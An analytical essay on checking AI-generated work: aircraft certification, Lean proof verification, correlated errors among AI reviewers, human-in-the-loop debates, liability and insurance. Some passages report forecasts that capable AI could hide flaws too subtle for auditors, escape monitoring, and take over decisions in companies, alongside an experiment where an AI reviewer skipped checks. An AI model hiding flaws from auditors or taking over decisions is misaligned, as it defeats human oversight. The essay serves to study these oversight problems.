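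The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries are a better example. Such batteries were new to large airliners, and Boeing had estimated that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two failed within ten days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

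The 787 also raises a difficulty for Downer's theory. Composites make up about half of its structure by weight, a big change from aluminium, and the composite structure has held up well. Downer treats composites as a cautious step because military aircraft had used them for decades, but he acknowledges Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regard the switch as a radical innovation. If people can decide afterwards which innovations were radical, the theory becomes hard to test.

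His argument is also relevant to certification by analysis. Bekemeyer and colleagues cite the nuclear industry as a precedent, since it already certifies much by analysis when tests would be too dangerous or expensive. Downer uses reactors as a warning, because there are too few of them, and their designs vary too much, for operating records ever to show whether the calculated failure rates are right.

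### Small changes and large ones

Downer's argument allows manufacturers to drop some tests when an AI system makes only small changes to an aircraft. If the system thickens a part or moves a fastener, most of the design stays the same, so most of its service record still applies. The FAA's structural categories lead to the same conclusion. I think manufacturers could drop tests soonest for changes like these, although they could often have dropped the same tests if a human had made the changes.

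Small changes can add up, however, so the last of 20 versions might be very different from the tested one even if each is nearly identical to the one before. Under the FAA's guidance, engineers deal with this by comparing a structure with tested designs, so they have to go back to the original test each time. An AI system told to save weight will also tend to remove material that looks unnecessary. Some of that material may have been protecting the old design from loads nobody had calculated, as extra material did in early versions of some bridge types.

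AI could also make designs change so often that no version builds up much of a record. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually. If they all share one version of a part and it never fails that year, the record supports the claim that it fails less than once in a million hours. If the hours are split evenly among 50 versions, each gets only 60,000, which supports a claim of less than once in 20,000 hours. The manufacturer could combine the records only if it had evidence that the differences between versions don't matter.

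Supporters of certification by analysis and Downer take opposite views of large design changes. Alonso is excited about certification by analysis because it could lead to designs that "we don't know how we're going to certify today". Button mentions blended wing bodies, in which the wing and fuselage form one shape. In Downer's view, such a design would have to build its record almost from the beginning. Simulation would be most useful for these aircraft, but they would also have the least data to check it against.

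One compromise is to build the record where failure does less harm. Airlines adopted composites and electronic flight controls after air forces had used them, and an AI-designed aircraft could fly for years as a drone or carry freight before it carries passengers. A small passenger fleet could then add to that record, as Rushby and colleagues think new airliners already do. This would take much longer than a computer needs to produce the design.

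### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can't always tell a small change from a large one. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they could never perfectly define a "light modification". The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to an existing design from the 1960s. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which affected handling, and had added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

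MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken activation. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would trigger. The NTSB had raised concerns in 2006 about how manufacturers and the FAA identified, assessed and documented hazards during certification.

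Delegation made the mistakes harder to catch. By late in the programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing. Boeing expanded MCAS during development to let it move the tail much further at low speed. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

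The final report of the House transportation committee, also from 2020, describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA didn't. In 2019, an international panel of regulators had found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on such employees.

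But delegation did not cause the original defect. Boeing's designers chose to rely on one sensor, and accepted practice let them make assumptions about how pilots would react. FAA engineers might have made the same mistake if they had read the same outdated documents. The agency also made a serious misjudgement of its own after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, according to the House committee. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed.

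In December 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate approvals to manufacturers' staff. The FAA must now review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new safety-critical feature before it lets a manufacturer's staff approve it. People restore checks after a visible failure, even in an industry with an excellent record.

The mistake most relevant to AI design may be outdated paperwork. If an AI system can revise a design every hour, reviewers can easily approve a safety assessment of an earlier version. Manufacturers would need to repeat the assessment whenever the design changes, or at least block approval until the assessment matches the current design.

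Even a well-designed aircraft needs checks on how it was built. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Downer points out that such a basic error is very unusual in an airliner and that ordinary inspection should catch it.

### What the FAA and EASA say about AI

Both agencies have written mostly about AI that works on board aircraft or alongside the people who operate them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, sets out seven principles, including introducing AI in small steps, using existing certification processes where possible, and distinguishing models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The Air Current highlights the roadmap's emphasis on treating AI as a tool, not a human. An AI system's makers therefore can't present it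 as a kind of licensed pilot, and somebody has to show that it is safe.

EASA has gone further towards detailed rules. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, covering AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with general requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In a separate draft paper, EASA explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all.

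These documents deal much less with AI as a design tool. The FAA planned a policy asking applicants to disclose AI that they use in their systems or "in the development of documents", and to discuss certification with the agency early, according to Urban Air Mobility News. That policy would cover a language model that drafts a safety assessment, but it is less clear whether it would cover software that designs a bracket.

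Existing rules already require the manufacturer to show that the bracket is strong enough, whether a person or a program designed it. If the shape is new, that will usually mean a physical test. An engineer's review of the drawings is probably easier to drop than that test, because the manufacturer could leave more of the review to software and still give the FAA the same evidence of strength.

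## Can machines take over the checking?

A manufacturer that relies on software alone to review a bracket's drawings needs a reason to trust the result. It has a good reason if checking the work is much easier than producing it, because a small, well-tested program can then check the output of a far more complicated one.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Mathematical proof fits this description best. Finding a proof may take years, but once somebody has written every step in a formal language, a program can usually check the proof in minutes or hours.

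The long-term effects of a drug are hard for a machine to check. A program can propose a molecule in minutes, but observing what ten years of taking it does to the heart takes at least ten years. An AI reviewer could shorten the wait only by predicting the effect, and people would need long trials to find out whether its predictions were right.

Catalini and colleagues call these two situations "easy" and "shaky" verification. Their example of shaky verification is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects before anyone had established what it did to a fetus. They also count protein folding as easy to verify, which seems too generous. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape quickly, but a biologist who wants independent confirmation may need months to grow a crystal and measure it.

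Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that some checks in university mathematics take little effort and are limited in scope, while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. A student can check an integral by differentiating the answer, which is routine. But to judge whether an epidemic model leaves out something important, the student has to know much of what its builder knew.

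In 2022, two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, argued about whether checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth wrote that the intuition that checking is easier comes from a class of problems in computer science called NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to one of these problems, such as a completed sudoku, but may have no quick way to find one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show whether checking is easier for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample was a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

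Christiano replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday life, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six feet tall. A pile barely over six feet is very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

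This reply works when the producer can supply an obviously good version. An engineer can ask for a thicker bracket, and a mathematician can ask for the proof in Lean, but a drug company can't ask for a new molecule that is obviously safe to take for ten years.

Wentworth had given a more worrying example earlier that year. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows indoor air outside, which draws warm air in through gaps in the house. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews, so nobody fixes the design, even though every customer has tried it. Christiano thought Wentworth had exaggerated the loss in efficiency, but the example shows that an easy check can miss a defect if the people doing it don't know what to look for.

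### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. A person or an AI system writes the definitions. A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. They write the statement: if *a* is even and *b* is even, then *a* + *b* is even.
3. They write the proof. Since *a* is even, it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, and *b* equals *s* + *s* for some *s*. So *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), and *r* + *s* is the whole number that the definition asks for.
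4. Lean turns the proof into one long expression that names a rule for every step, including the rules for rearranging a sum.
5. A small program called the kernel goes through the expression. It confirms that each rule applies where the proof uses it, and that the result is exactly the statement from step 2. If a single step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

The only idea in this proof is to use *r* + *s*, and whoever writes the proof supplies it. The kernel compares symbols with rules in the same way whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. Mathematicians therefore have to trust several thousand lines of kernel code instead of the model.

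An author can cheat by writing "sorry" in place of a step, which makes Lean continue without a proof, or by adding their own unproved assumption. Lean can list both. The Lean proofs that OpenAI released for ten results in August 2026 had no "sorry" gaps, according to Quartz (2026).

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organised a formal version, which his team finished in 2014. AI has made this much quicker. According to Mint, OpenAI says its model developed its Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and formalisation and verification took another 17 hours.

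### Does the statement say what was meant?

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) explains that the kernel checks the proof of a statement as written, and a person has to check that the statement is the intended one. This is the specification problem, and it can be subtle even in mathematics. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared both as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Authors who forget these conventions can prove something different from what they had in mind.

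A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean will accept a proof that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a research theorem it could be spread over several definitions and harder to notice.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, and for a well-known problem people need to do it only once. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, reviewers examine each new problem, and a program verifies the submitted solutions.

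Checking is harder if an AI system also chooses the question. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not comment. If the mathematicians are right, nobody had a question in mind beforehand to compare with the formal statement, and a reader has to decide whether the theorem is worth having.

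Anders Hansen's team found a different kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes release, between the Lean code and the accompanying paper. A correct Lean proof does not show that the paper's proof is correct if the paper argues differently, and most mathematicians will learn the argument from the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of AI-generated math manuscripts shows how much checking is left to people when machines check only some of the results. The model received roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Of the main results, 42% have Lean proofs, so if each family has one main result, about 216 main results do not.

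OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Those results also worry the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. A proof assistant catches slips like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. Alex Townsend of Cornell University wasn't surprised that the error had spread from one manuscript to others, and he thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

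Independent mathematicians have examined only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. The release also includes claimed proofs of famous conjectures. When International Business Times reported on the release, mathematicians had not confirmed these proofs, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

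Many of the complaints are about things Lean doesn't check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work. A colleague of Melissa Lee, at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important. All ten August results had Lean proofs, but according to Scientific American, OpenAI seemed to ignore two recent papers that had made progress on one of the problems in its press release.

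Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Readers who see only the successes can't estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. An AI reviewer that accepts every correct proof and catches 90% of the wrong ones would pass 400 correct proofs and 360 wrong ones, so nearly half of the published proofs would be wrong. The real share is surely much lower, because a good model often recognises that it has failed. For results with Lean proofs, the number of failed attempts hardly matters, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs.

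A company's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for checking it in Lean. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct. But one that it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

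### Checkers that miss the same things

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so companies increasingly ask one AI model to review another's output. If one reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same defects:

share of defects that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

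If two reviewers each miss 10% of defects and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. They still miss 10% together if they both miss the same defects.

Real reviewers will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a share *c* of defects is invisible to every copy of a reviewer, for example because all the copies learned the same wrong fact, and each copy misses the other defects independently with chance *r*. Then *k* copies together miss

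*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*^*k*

In the table, a single reviewer always misses 10% of defects.

| Defects that no copy can see | Missed by two copies | Missed by five copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding copies never brings the share of missed defects below *c*. A less accurate reviewer with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than another copy. A person who misses 30% of defects, independently of the AI, would reduce the combined share missed to 3%, whereas five copies that all miss the same 5% of defects would together miss at least 5%.

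Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

People share blind spots too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Adding a physical test or a proof assistant to an AI review is better than adding any second opinion, because the result doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes.

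Catalini and colleagues worry that shared errors could go unnoticed throughout the economy. AI checking becomes cheaper as computing power grows, so firms can afford to check more tasks, and the share of work that counts as verified holds steady or rises. But if the checker and the producer fail in the same ways, they argue, work can drift further from what people wanted without that share falling. In their model, they multiply the rate of drift by a factor much larger than 1, but they don't estimate the factor, so they don't show how large the danger is.

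Outsiders usually can't tell how independent a checker is. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found clear evidence of records of the agents' actions in 37 of them, but clear evidence that whatever validated the results was independent in only 4. Some developers may have independent checks that they don't describe in public.

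### An AI reviewer that believes a good record

An AI reviewer can also miss defects because it doesn't look for them. Lijo, whose model of checking predicts that over-trust makes work faster and worse, tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet reviewed short financial briefs in which another AI model had reported nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs, and Sonnet could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

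In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, it caught every error. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. It missed the errors in three-quarters of the flawed briefs, or 22.5% of all briefs. Under the time values Lijo had set, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble.

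The AI reviewer corrected every error on the lines it looked up, so the whole loss came from lines it didn't look up. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

This resembles human complacency, but it may be easier to fix. The reviewer was following the costs in its instructions, and a firm can instead tell an AI reviewer to look up every figure. The AI will do so without getting bored. The firm can also withhold the producer's track record. Lijo cites work on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to detect errors, while warning about it did not. Jarred Sumner did something similar with the Bun port when he told his AI reviewers to assume each change was wrong.

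The experiment was small and used one reviewer model with planted errors. It also gave an example of unnecessary checking. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate trial where the reviewer was told nothing about the drafts, it checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer's model write the briefs alone, and the final briefs were no more accurate.

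### Research without a simple check

Scientific claims are harder to check than figures in a financial filing, because often no document contains the right answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 systems that carry out some or all of the steps of research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported check that their findings were new.

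Nine of these systems could propose, test and revise ideas without a person. Seven of them tested ideas only by an automatic re-run, and the developers of an eighth claimed a stronger check that nobody outside had confirmed. The only system with an externally validated check predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues also cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system built on GPT-4, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and current ones are much better, but the survey suggests that developers have put more effort into producing results than into checking them.

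Even a physical experiment doesn't settle a question if a program misreads the result. In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The software that predicted the targets had modelled each element as having its own positions. The Berkeley team accepted that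 a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended its claim that the laboratory could make its target compounds.

The A-Lab dispute is a physical example of a shared blind spot. The predictions left out this kind of disorder, and the automatic analysis compared the products with those predictions, so it was unlikely to detect it. Chemists outside the project recognised the pattern because they knew of similar compounds.

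### What people still have to do

One remaining human job is to set the specification. In mathematics, this means reading the formal statement and its definitions. For an aircraft bracket, it means remembering to include loads such as vibration from a nearby pump. An AI system can suggest loads that the engineers have forgotten, but somebody has to decide what the bracket is for and how much risk is acceptable.

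People also have to audit the checker. Planted errors can test AI reviewers as they do human ones, and a firm can run thousands of these tests cheaply. But the result depends on which kinds of error it plants. When Lijo put another company's figure into a brief, the reviewer caught it 89% of the time, because the figure then appeared twice. It caught the other kinds 44% to 67% of the time. A firm that planted only the first kind would greatly overestimate its reviewer. The firm also has to repeat the audit whenever the checker changes, since a new version may miss different errors.

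The last job is deciding what to do when checkers disagree. Suppose two AI reviewers examine 10,000 designs, of which 100 are defective. Each catches 90% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of good designs, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18 defective designs and 388 good ones, and both will pass one defective design. A person who examines only the disagreements has 406 designs to check instead of 10,000.

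Only about one in 23 of those designs is defective, so the reader faces the familiar problem of finding rare defects. If half of the defective designs that each reviewer misses are also missed by the other, about five will pass both reviewers and the reader will never see them. Auditors therefore also need to read a random sample of the designs on which the reviewers agree.

How to handle a disagreement between two reviewers depends on the consequences of being wrong. A company with thousands of candidate molecules can discard every one that either reviewer flags, because it will have plenty left. A regulator with a single application for a promising drug can't do that, so someone has to find out which reviewer is right, often by ordering another test.

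## Should human scientists and engineers stay in the loop?

Someone who only settles disagreements between AI reviewers no longer approves every design. Some advocates of human control over AI would accept this because they think audits and alarms work better than having a person approve each output. Others doubt that any such arrangement will last once machines are much more capable than their supervisors.

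### Will caution or competition set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

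Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason to keep humans in the loop, because tests often miss the ways a complicated model can fail. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already spotted as correct predictions.

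They prefer to keep control through audits before and during use, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and automatic shutdowns. They don't expect people to keep control by approving every output. In most settings, they argue, this gives up so much of the benefit of automation that the reviewer ends up approving outputs without really checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. They also predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

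The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that they look at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

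Both sides have evidence for the kind of work they describe. A doctor can ask ChatGPT a question without anyone's permission, but a company can't sell a drug or an airliner until a regulator approves it. Aggressive companies can therefore determine how quickly checks inside the firm change, such as a chemist's review of a molecule, while regulators determine how quickly clinical trials and strength tests change. Software usually doesn't need a regulator's approval, and at the company He and colleagues studied, people came to review a much smaller share of code changes.

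The AI Futures Project expects that AI companies with far more capable systems will use them to influence officials and reduce bureaucratic requirements. If that happens, regulatory approval may slow adoption much less than it does now.

The two sides also disagree about how long audits and monitoring will work. The AI Futures Project wants to use them but thinks they suit an early stage, when AI systems are close to human level. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen designs will probably notice if a machine makes honest mistakes in 5% of its designs, but might learn little about a machine that could hide flaws too subtle for any person to find. Narayanan and Kapoor think this situation is unlikely to become normal, because people will have AI tools too.

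The disagreement matters less for the next few years. In November 2025, both groups agreed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that in 2029 AI may still be too unreliable for settings that demand very high assurance. The faster-progress group would consider handing over important decisions later, once people have rigorously shown that the AI is trustworthy or adequately controlled.

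Narayanan has since reported tests of AI agents that three companies released over about two years, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave in Seoul in July. The agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time could always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it could fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm could safely stop checking some tasks only in the first case.

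### Companies that have to defer to AI

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the competition argument to Narayanan in an April 2025 conversation titled *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She describes companies whose human chief executives are in charge only on paper. They have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do.

Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world" but that he was "not sure it's a safety risk". He said a company without internet access couldn't compete today either, and he expects jobs to keep shifting towards whatever AI can't yet do. He expects the change to take decades, which would leave time to rethink safety as it happens.

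Cotra worries that AI systems could take over broad decisions inside AI companies within a few years, before the public or governments notice. Narayanan agreed that company records showing AI systems taking over decisions like these, including purchasing and moving large sums of money, would substantially change his views. He would then expect a more sudden effect on everyone else.

The comparison with the internet is incomplete, because a chief executive who reads a market report online can still ask someone else whether it is right. A company that defers to AI because nobody there can judge the AI's decisions also can't tell when to stop deferring. An engineering firm would be in this position if its engineers signed designs they could neither assess nor test.

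Narayanan sounded more worried in his 2026 keynote. He called a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, "already dystopian", even if the AI does what its makers intended. This doesn't quite contradict what he told Cotra, who had asked about companies that people still formally ran. But he now argues that laws and politics should prevent AI from owning and running companies, mainly to protect human dignity and democratic government.

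### Who answers for a failed design?

One argument for keeping people in the loop is that someone has to be accountable for failures. Courts can't fine a design program, and licensing boards can't bar it from practice.

Licensed engineers in the United States have a duty called "responsible charge". *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT), explains the state's version. Engineers must directly control and supervise the work they certify, have full professional knowledge of it, and be able to change or reject it as it develops and answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer who first sees an AI system's design on the day they sign it would struggle to meet this standard.

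Under the state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), engineers remain fully responsible however much AI helps them. They must also keep calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to show that they were in charge.

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered an example in which "Engineer A" used AI-assisted drafting tools to prepare design documents and reviewed them only at a high level. The client then found that dimensions didn't line up and that required safety features were missing. The board concluded that using the tools was ethical in itself but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. It saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

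Opinions like this guide the profession but don't determine who pays for the damage. They also don't cover many of the people who design aircraft and drugs, because many US states let manufacturers' employees do engineering work without a licence. In its position statement, NSPE (2023) says that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would make some of a design tool's builders personally responsible, as well as its users.

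When a design injures someone, a court often first asks whether the firm was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose and sunk, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Hand's test is close to the break-even rule for checking, except that it also counts other people's losses. A firm could therefore argue that skipping a human check was reasonable because its machine's error rate was very low, but it would need good records to prove that rate.

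The same reasoning could one day count against human checking. In a 1932 case about tugboats caught in a storm, Hand's appeal court held the owner liable for not having working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry them. If machine reviewers become clearly better than people at finding defects, a firm that relies on a person alone may have trouble defending itself.

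### Liability without carelessness

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, injured people have to show that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, as well as digital files that tell a machine how to make a physical object, such as the file for a 3D-printed bracket.

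A passenger injured by a defective bracket could claim against the aircraft's manufacturer and probably against the maker of the bracket. It is less clear whether the company that supplied the design software would also be liable, because its program is not part of the aircraft.

AI could make a defect hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants make their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A company that kept no record of how it checked an AI-generated design could struggle to rebut these presumptions.

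Companies may have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries can restrict this defence. A manufacturer that chose not to look for a discoverable defect can't rely on it.

The directive weakens the accountability argument for having a person approve each design, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective bracket whether or not an engineer checked it. The manufacturer therefore has reason to use whichever check finds the most defects for the money, and that may be an automated one.

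Naming a human reviewer can make accountability worse. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If a company gives a junior engineer five minutes to approve a design, a court can use the signature to assign blame, but the signature doesn't make the design safer.

### What will insurers cover?

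Liability affects a firm's choices partly through the price of insurance. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), based on interviews with industry leaders, warns engineering firms that AI creates risks throughout their business. Their insurers have started to decide which of those risks to cover.

Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In late 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission for their own AI exclusions. Engineers usually have separate professional liability insurance, so cover for an AI-assisted design depends on that policy's wording.

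Other insurers see a business opportunity. The German company Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems performing badly since 2018. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI errors through a company called Armilla, which assesses the systems first.

Insurers could end up deciding how much human checking continues. An insurer with little data on a new AI system may require a person to approve every design, simply because that is familiar. If claims later show that machine-checked designs fail less often, the insurer can offer a discount for machine checking. In the near future, insurers seem more likely to require human approval than to offer that discount, because serious failures are rare and collecting enough claims takes years.

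### One flaw in thousands of designs

Insurers also have reason to be wary of relying on one AI system, because a single flaw could ruin every part it designs. Suppose 10,000 engineers each design one part, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 parts will be bad. If one AI system designs all 10,000 parts and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every one, the average is still 100 bad parts, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. An insurer can plan for about 100 claims much more easily than for a 1% chance of 10,000.

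The risk of shared flaws is a good reason for people to keep checking AI designs, but not for reading every one. If a flaw affects 10% of designs, a thorough check of 30 random ones has a 96% chance of finding an affected design. If it affects 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance. A shared flaw is also easier to fix than 100 unrelated mistakes by 100 engineers, which need 100 separate investigations. Once someone finds the shared flaw, the firm can correct the AI system, search its other designs for the same mistake and recall the affected parts.

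Sampling works less well for flaws that depend on unusual conditions. A design program might get every bracket right except those that must withstand extreme cold, and a random sample could easily contain none of these. The firm should choose some checks to cover rare conditions. It could also limit how many products rely on one version of the program until some of them have been in service for a while.

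### Do people need to understand what they rely on?

Narayanan argues in his keynote that automating science reflects a misunderstanding of its purpose, to which human understanding is central. He says people who see research only as solving problems treat understanding as friction to remove. He predicts new jobs for people who study AI-generated solutions and work out what humans can learn from them.

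Concern about safety leads Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, to a similar conclusion. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that developers should build AI systems that do AI research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They consider this safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself without people, and they expect the partnership to make people more capable.

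The best reply is that people have long relied on things they didn't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. If a trial shows that an AI-designed drug saves lives, it would be wrong to withhold it just because nobody knows how it works.

But understanding can help people predict where something will fail. Someone who knew that Epic's sepsis tool used antibiotic prescriptions could have seen the problem before any hospital bought it. The company's test results were misleading. People who only know that a design has passed its tests can say little about how it will perform under conditions the tests left out.

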